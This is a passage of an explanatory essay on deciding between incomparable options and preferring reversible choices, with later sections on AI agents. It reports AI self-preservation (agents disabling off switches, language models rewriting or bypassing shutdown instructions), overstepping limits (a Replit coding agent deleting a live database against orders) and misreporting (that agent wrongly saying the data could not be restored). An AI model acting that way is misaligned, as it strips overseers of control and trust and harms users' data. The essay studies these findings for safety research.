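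Krijnen and colleagues think that people use importance as a cue for how much time a decision should take, a habit that usually makes sense but sometimes leads to pointless delay. The theory in Hill's *Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (2015) may make some of these delays look more reasonable. In the model, more important decisions can call for more confidence. A person chooses if the beliefs they hold with enough confidence support one option. Otherwise, they defer if the burden of deferring is smaller than the psychological burden of deciding while unsure, and go with their best guess if it isn't.

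On this theory, someone might reasonably give up $20 to avoid choosing a course while unsure. But if they feel no surer next month, they will face the same discomfort and may keep paying to avoid it. Hill's model also concerns doubt about facts, so it would need changes to cover a person who knows all the facts about two careers and still cannot rank them.

### Satisfaction with reversible choices

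People also seem to misjudge how they will feel about a choice they can reverse. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert asked photography students to choose which of their prints to keep. Only some could change their minds later. The students expected this to make no difference to how much they liked their prints, but those who could change their minds liked them less. In another study, most people wanted the chance to change their minds.

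Gilbert and Ebert suggest that people come to like what they cannot change, and that the chance to exchange it interferes with this. The finding is limited evidence about larger decisions, because a photograph matters much less than a career, and a person who can leave a bad job may be glad of it for years. Liking something more also doesn't make it a better choice. The students who could still exchange their prints may have judged them more accurately because they had a reason to notice the faults.

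Reversibility can also help people to commit. In Krijnen and colleagues' laptop experiment, 79% of people would buy one of the two laptops if they had a six-month trial, compared with 67% if they could not return it. Krijnen and colleagues also mention Save More Tomorrow, a retirement scheme which emphasised that workers could change their decisions at any time. More people joined and they saved more, although other features of the scheme contributed. A person who keeps putting off a choice may therefore lose less by taking a reversible option than by waiting for certainty.

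### Human costs and rational requirements

If people are less satisfied with reversible choices, they should count that loss before they apply the reversibility rule. But a small loss will not usually change which option the rule selects. Suppose the residents of the valley would be less content with Protect because a later council could lift the protection. Like the earlier bonus for openness, this loss would have to exceed 5 points on every permissible weighting to rank the two options. If it is smaller, the rule still selects Protect, even though the residents will be less content with it.

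Someone could choose the reversible option and then stop thinking about the alternatives. This might restore some of the satisfaction that the students in Gilbert and Ebert's experiment lost, but it would make being able to change course less useful. A compromise is to review the decision only on a fixed date or when something important changes.

How often people defer a choice doesn't show whether they should. People who put off choosing from a menu with one headset could not benefit from waiting, and waiting would be no more sensible if everyone did it. The drawbacks of keeping options open also depend on human psychology. An agent that doesn't grow fond of what it cannot change loses no satisfaction by keeping a choice open, and an agent that feels no discomfort when deciding has no reason to give anything up to avoid it. The circular choices with the removable plant, by contrast, follow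 from the tie-breaker and the council's values, regardless of how anyone feels about the result.

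## Artificial agents: simulations, instructions and deployed behaviour

An artificial agent can use the reversibility rule as a tie-breaker only if it can tell that its values leave two options unranked. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents cannot do this, because their designers build them to find the best option, and when options are incomparable, none is best.

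### Can an optimiser recognise incomparability?

Engineers usually handle several objectives in one of two ways. The more common is to give each objective a weight and add up the weighted scores. A self-driving car's planner, for example, scores each path for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then chooses the path with the best total. A planner that used a single weight of 0.5 in the valley would treat Build and Protect as an ordinary tie, which the slightest improvement to the dam would break.

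The alternative is to discard every option that another beats on one objective and at least matches on the rest. Wang's example is a study of allocating donated livers in the United States that identified the policies that survive this test and left policymakers to choose among them. Build and Protect would both survive. So would both options in a choice between Protect and a footpath scheme scoring (1, 1), even though the council prefers Protect on every permissible weighting. Two equally good options can also survive. The test therefore can't distinguish incomparable options from ranked or equal ones.

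An agent might instead treat nearly equal probabilities for two actions as a sign that the choice between them is hard. Wang replies that equally good options or missing facts can produce the same even split.

Wang proposes to solve this with an ensemble of scoring models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers it; otherwise, it treats the options as incomparable. Each model corresponds to one of the council's permissible weightings, so Wang's argument seems to apply more to agents with a single scoring rule than to optimisers in general. Wang has not tested the ensemble and expects it to be slower and more expensive to run.

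The argument also does not transfer directly to large language models, which now run many of the most capable agents. Wang accepts this, but thinks that a language model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona is only playing the part of someone who chooses. That view is harder to maintain when the model can act on its choice by booking the flight. Wang adds that behaviour alone cannot clearly distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty. Slightly improving one option can help rule out equality, but an agent that is unsure which option is better may also ignore the improvement.

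Wang considers three responses for an agent that has found a gap: it can ask a person, pick arbitrarily, or revise its own objectives until it has a preference. Asking a person is often too slow for a car in traffic, and Wang warns that an agent free to revise its objectives might adopt ones that its users reject. The reversibility rule could be a fourth response, since it needs neither a person nor a change of objectives. But it would not "resolve" the choice in Wang's sense, because the agent would still have no preference between the options.

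### Learning from people who cannot rank

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe a procedure closer in structure to the tie-breaker. They observe that a two-stage procedure like Levi's can explain many patterns in human choice, although in their version the first stage keeps every option that no other option beats, and the second often involves some randomness. Keeping options open could serve as the second-stage criterion, but they do not propose this. They are describing how people choose, and they are concerned with what a machine will learn by watching them.

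Suppose a robot tries to help a council and learns the council's values from its past choices. The robot has an idea for improving on the status quo, and it can carry the idea out, do nothing, or defer to the council, which may then approve the idea or switch the robot off. Deferring is always optimal if the council never makes mistakes and the robot is unsure what the council values. It is never optimal if the council sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain what the council values.

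Benavoli and colleagues assume that the council, when forced to choose between options it cannot rank, settles on a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. If the weight on livelihoods averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, the council will choose Build about 84% of the time and Protect the other 16%. A robot that assumes the council has a complete ranking will treat the Protect choices as mistakes. If the robot is also certain about the council's values, it will stop deferring to the council, even though the council has made no mistake.

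The remedy is to let people report that they cannot rank two options, and to have the robot learn several scales of value instead of one. Then, if the council makes no mistakes and the robot is unsure of its values, no other action is better than deferring. This matters in practice for language models, because developers often train them on people's choices between pairs of answers, and people usually have to pick one.

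The model supports deferring under uncertainty and recording when options are incomparable, but not choosing the more reversible option. Benavoli and colleagues assume that if the council cannot rank the robot's idea against the status quo, it keeps the status quo, even if the idea would be easier to undo.

### Penalties for closing off states

Researchers had begun to build agents that avoid irreversible actions several years earlier, for a different reason. These agents use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly may knock over a vase on the way, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers looked for a general penalty on side effects.

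Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract such a penalty from the reward at every step:

reward for the task − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here *d* measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, and β sets how much that matters. An obvious choice for *d* is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

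R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*, γ is a number up to 1 that discounts slow routes, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. A state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90 if γ is 0.99, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The simplest penalty is 1 − R(current; baseline).

The test used a small grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. On the shortest route it pushes the box down into a corner, where nobody can get it out. On a slightly longer route it pushes the box to the right, and can push the box back later. The simple penalty failed, and the agent always took the short route. Both routes receive the maximum penalty because the agent can't restore the exact starting position on either one. Even if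 it pushes the box right and then back, it ends up on the other side of the box. Someone who described the valley's outcomes too exactly would have the same problem.

*Relative reachability* avoids this by considering every state the agent might want to reach:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0),

where the sum is over all states *s*, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose there are 100 states, all within reach at the baseline, and γ is 1. If 40 of them require the box to be out of the corner, pushing it there brings a penalty of 0.4. If pushing it right rules out only five, the penalty is 0.05. With relative reachability, the agent learned the safer route and performed almost perfectly.

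When γ is 1 and nothing happens by chance, this penalty counts the states the agent has made unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about. The council did the same to avoid being swayed by ten colours of dam.

The agent ranks all its options by a single number, the reward minus the penalty, so no two options are incomparable. β is the rate at which it trades flexibility for success. This is the form of the reversibility rule that gives flexibility a weight in every decision. For example, an agent that gains 2 points by closing off 40% of its states will do so if β is less than 5.

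### Compared with what?

The agent's behaviour also depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in two more grids. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a diner while the agent walks to a goal. In the other, a vase is about to fall off a belt, and the agent gets 50 points for rescuing it. The table gives the results for relative reachability with γ at 0.99.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Sushi | Vase |
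|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Takes the sushi off the belt | Rescues the vase |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase |

An agent penalised for irreversible changes from the starting state avoids a penalty by stopping a diner from eating his lunch, because eating is irreversible. If the agent instead compares the present with a world where it never acted, it faces a continuing penalty for keeping a vase intact that would otherwise have broken, so it lets the vase break once it has its reward.

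The stepwise baseline avoids both problems but has trouble with delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the breakage seems as if it would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project forward both the world where the agent acts and the world where it does nothing before comparing them. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills, so the agent would face no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

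These cases also complicate the council's choice among Build, Protect and Wait, because some options can disappear without anyone acting. If the farms in the valley are already failing, Protect keeps the wild river available while a farming community is lost. An agent that used the starting state as its baseline would have a reason to save the farms, while one that used inaction would treat their loss as something that would have happened anyway.

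### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. Their agent has its own task and a set of auxiliary goals, which the designers can generate at random. A later version of the formula, from Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, is

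R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where *R* is the task reward, *n* is the number of auxiliary goals and λ sets the size of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and pursued that goal from then on, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent pays for any action that changes how well it could pursue the other goals.

Turner and colleagues argue that random goals can protect things people care about because actions like breaking equipment interfere with many goals at once, probably including the right one. In their small grids, five random goals were enough to produce good behaviour.

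The 2020 paper used SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of cells grow and die. Agents earned points for creating or removing certain cells, and the experimenters measured how far they disturbed green cells that the reward did not mention. In the hardest task, where new cells appeared at random, an agent with a single auxiliary goal earned 111% of the reward of an agent with no penalty and caused 39% of the side effects. In another task, it still caused about three-quarters of the side effects.

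If the penalty is too large, an agent can postpone its task endlessly. In the 2019 grids, reaching the goal ended the game, so the agent could no longer pursue anything else. With that paper's scaling, finishing was worth 1 − λ, so the agent never finished when the penalty weight λ was above 1. In SafeLife, agents with a large enough penalty stopped moving.

The case for this method is that designers may specify the wrong reward and correct it later, and the correction is useless if the agent has already broken the equipment. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses penalties on side effects through games in which the goal is specified late. This argument is close to Arrow and Fisher's, with the corrected goal in place of new information about the land. Like theirs, it gives no reason to prefer the more open option if the designers' own values leave two options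 permanently unranked.

### Learning what cannot be undone

An agent in a small grid can check which states it can still reach, but an agent in a complicated world usually can't. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* points out that judging whether an action is reversible requires some knowledge of physics, which an agent learning by trial and error doesn't normally have.

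Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, found a way to estimate reversibility from experience. They define an action's degree of reversibility within *K* steps as the highest probability, over all the ways the agent could behave afterwards, of returning to the original state in that time:

φ_K(s, a) = sup P(the agent returns to s within K steps | it takes a in s)

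This definition includes an agent and a time limit, which any workable measure of openness needs, but it sets no limit on cost. Since the exact value is hard to calculate, Grinsztajn and colleagues train a neural network on an easier task, predicting which of two observations from the agent's past, shown in random order, came first. If a glass is always whole before it is broken, the step from whole to broken is probably irreversible. If a door is open before it is closed about as often as the reverse, the network can only guess, which suggests that the agent can open and close it freely.

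Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that, for a fixed way of behaving, the resulting score is at least half the probability that the agent returns. A score near zero therefore shows that the agent rarely goes back, but it might still be able to. For example, if an agent always walks from the kitchen to the hall and never back, the walk looks irreversible. They reduce this problem by having the agent try varied actions, but the guarantee is weak. Even if the agent takes every action at least 10% of the time, an action it could undo in three steps might score as low as 0.0005.

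They use the score in two ways. Their exploration method subtracts a penalty for actions that seem hard to reverse, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Their control method rejects any action whose score falls below a threshold and makes the agent pick again. The control method therefore checks reversibility first, whereas the tie-breaker considers it only after values have failed to rank the options. A council that used the control method would reject the dam for being permanent, even if the dam was better on every weighting.

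### Later tests

Later work has mostly studied what an agent should do about irreversible states and how well it can recognise them. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes an agent that trains a classifier to judge whether its current state is irreversible, so that a person does not have to watch it constantly.

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, drop the neural network and record how often the agent returns to a state within *K* steps. They also let it undo a step that turns out much worse than expected. In a simple game where the agent walks along a cliff, this reduced falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average score by 55%. Most of the improvement came from the undo operation, which puts the agent back where it was. That is easy in a game but impossible for a robot that has gone over a real cliff, so the experiment is better evidence of the value of being able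 to undo a step than of how to choose when steps can't be undone.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested agents that have to keep learning without anyone resetting them. Its simulated tasks have a setting, from 0 to 1, that controls how severe or extensive the irreversible hazards are. In one task, a robot arm moves objects around a table and cannot retrieve any that fall off. As the target positions moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the object lost rose from 10% to 95%. Agents that started afresh after each attempt lost none.

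The difficulty of the task could also have explained the failures, so Shaik and Venkataraman repeated the test with a shelf just below the table's edge, where the arm could retrieve fallen objects. Objects left the table equally often, but no run ended with one lost. This is good evidence that irreversibility itself caused the failures. In the navigation task, methods designed for safety did no better as the trap grew, including one from the same family as those that avoid hazardous states.

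An agent that acts for a long time can't rely on being careful most of the time. If each step carries a 0.1% chance of an irreversible mistake, the agent has about a 37% chance of avoiding one over 1,000 steps and less than a 1% chance over 5,000.

Shaik and Venkataraman also find a flaw in judging reversibility from the order of events. Once an object is lying on the floor, a recording of it looks the same forwards and backwards, so the method can't distinguish an object at rest from one that is lost for good. Their own test copies the simulated state and searches for a way back. This works better but is not conclusive, because the search can miss a route that exists.

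In all these experiments, the agent either has a clear goal or faces a state that is bad for any goal it might have. The experiments help with measuring reversibility, which the reversibility rule requires, but provide no evidence about how an agent should choose between incomparable options.

### Whose options stay open?

The agent with the sushi kept more states within its own reach by taking away the diner's lunch. The same conflict arises when people want to shut an agent down. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent that could disable its off switch before somebody used it. When they compared the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and penalised only lost options, the agent disabled the switch. An agent that is off can reach nothing, so staying on lost it no options.

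Turner and colleagues avoid this by penalising gains as well as losses, so their formula takes the absolute value of each change. An agent that disables its off switch can then pursue almost any goal much better, so it receives a large penalty. In their five test grids, the full version of their agent left the switch alone, while a version that penalised only losses disabled it. But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalising gains also discourages useful improvements. An agent that built a bridge would be penalised for every new place it could now reach.

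An agent may keep its options open even if nobody designed it to. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves a general result about this. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and later choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these outcomes, each representing a possible goal. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, the agent can reach the best outcome only by staying on, so an agent that does whatever is best for its goal will avoid shutdown for three-quarters of these goals. With 99 other outcomes instead of three, it would do so for 99% of them.

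The general proof also rearranges rewards. If a goal makes the smaller set of outcomes best, swapping the rewards of those outcomes with those of matching outcomes in the larger set produces a goal that favours the larger set. So at least as many rearrangements favour more options as favour fewer. The theorem requires the larger set to contain something like a copy of the smaller one, and the agent to care enough about the distant future.

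The result concerns perfect optimisers and counts possible goals. It does not give the probability that a trained system will resist shutdown, since training does not pick goals at random and rarely produces a perfect optimiser. The agents in the theorem also have complete rankings, and they keep options open because this helps them get what they rank highest. An agent that followed the reversibility rule on its own behalf would have a further reason to keep options open, which would apply even when its goals did not rank those options.

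Suppose an agent manages a reservoir for the council and can't rank two plans for the summer. It could store all the water and decide each week how much to release, or release a fixed share now and let farmers downstream decide how to use it. The first plan leaves the agent more choices and the farmers fewer. An agent following a rule to keep options open would therefore store the water if the rule covered its own options, but release it if the rule covered the farmers'. An AI agent has no obvious claim to have its own options protected, so the rule should name the people whose options it is meant to protect.

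Even then, the people may disagree. Townspeople who want a full reservoir in August lose an option when the farmers gain one. Whoever uses the rule has to decide whose choices count for more, and their values may not settle that comparison either.

### Language-model agents

Shutdown experiments are some of the clearest tests of whether language models protect their own options. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Benavoli and colleagues describe in simplified form, a model works through a series of tasks and learns that it will be shut down when it starts the next one. Some models allowed the shutdown, but others, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instruction so they could continue. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than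 in the user's message.

These were 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently. The test also does not show that the models valued having options, because a model whose only goal was to finish its tasks would have the same reason to stay on. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of progress on a task could outweigh it. This is a complete ranking with shutdown at the top, which suits cases where people know what they want the agent to do but would not help an agent whose instructions left two options unranked.

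Developers' written instructions also treat irreversible actions mainly as a matter of caution. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks for special care before potentially destructive actions, because mistakes in autonomous work can spread. It says that pausing for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. Where stopping would waste a lot of time, it suggests that the model keep working and make its choices clear and easy to reverse. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models to limit side effects when acting for a user, especially those that are hard to undo.

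This advice makes sense when an agent may have misunderstood its task. A user who asks for a tidy folder might not want the only copy of a contract deleted, and a quick question would settle it. But a question helps less when the user has no ranking either. If the council's agent asks whether to sign the contract for the dam, the council still has no ranking to base an answer on. Anthropic's suggestion supports preferring a reversible course while the agent waits for an answer, but it does not imply that the council should protect the valley because protection is easier to undo.

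A well-known incident in July 2025 shows what ordinary caution is meant to prevent. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that it could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded.

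Lemkin had given a clear instruction, and leaving the database alone was better by any standard he might have held, so the options were not incomparable and the agent had no need for a tie-breaker. The incident is more useful as a warning that an agent can misjudge whether its own action is reversible, as this one did. It might have made the same mistake if it had been choosing between two unranked options by asking which one it could undo. Replit responded by separating the databases that its agents use for development from the live ones, so that a mistake during testing would no longer reach a customer's data.
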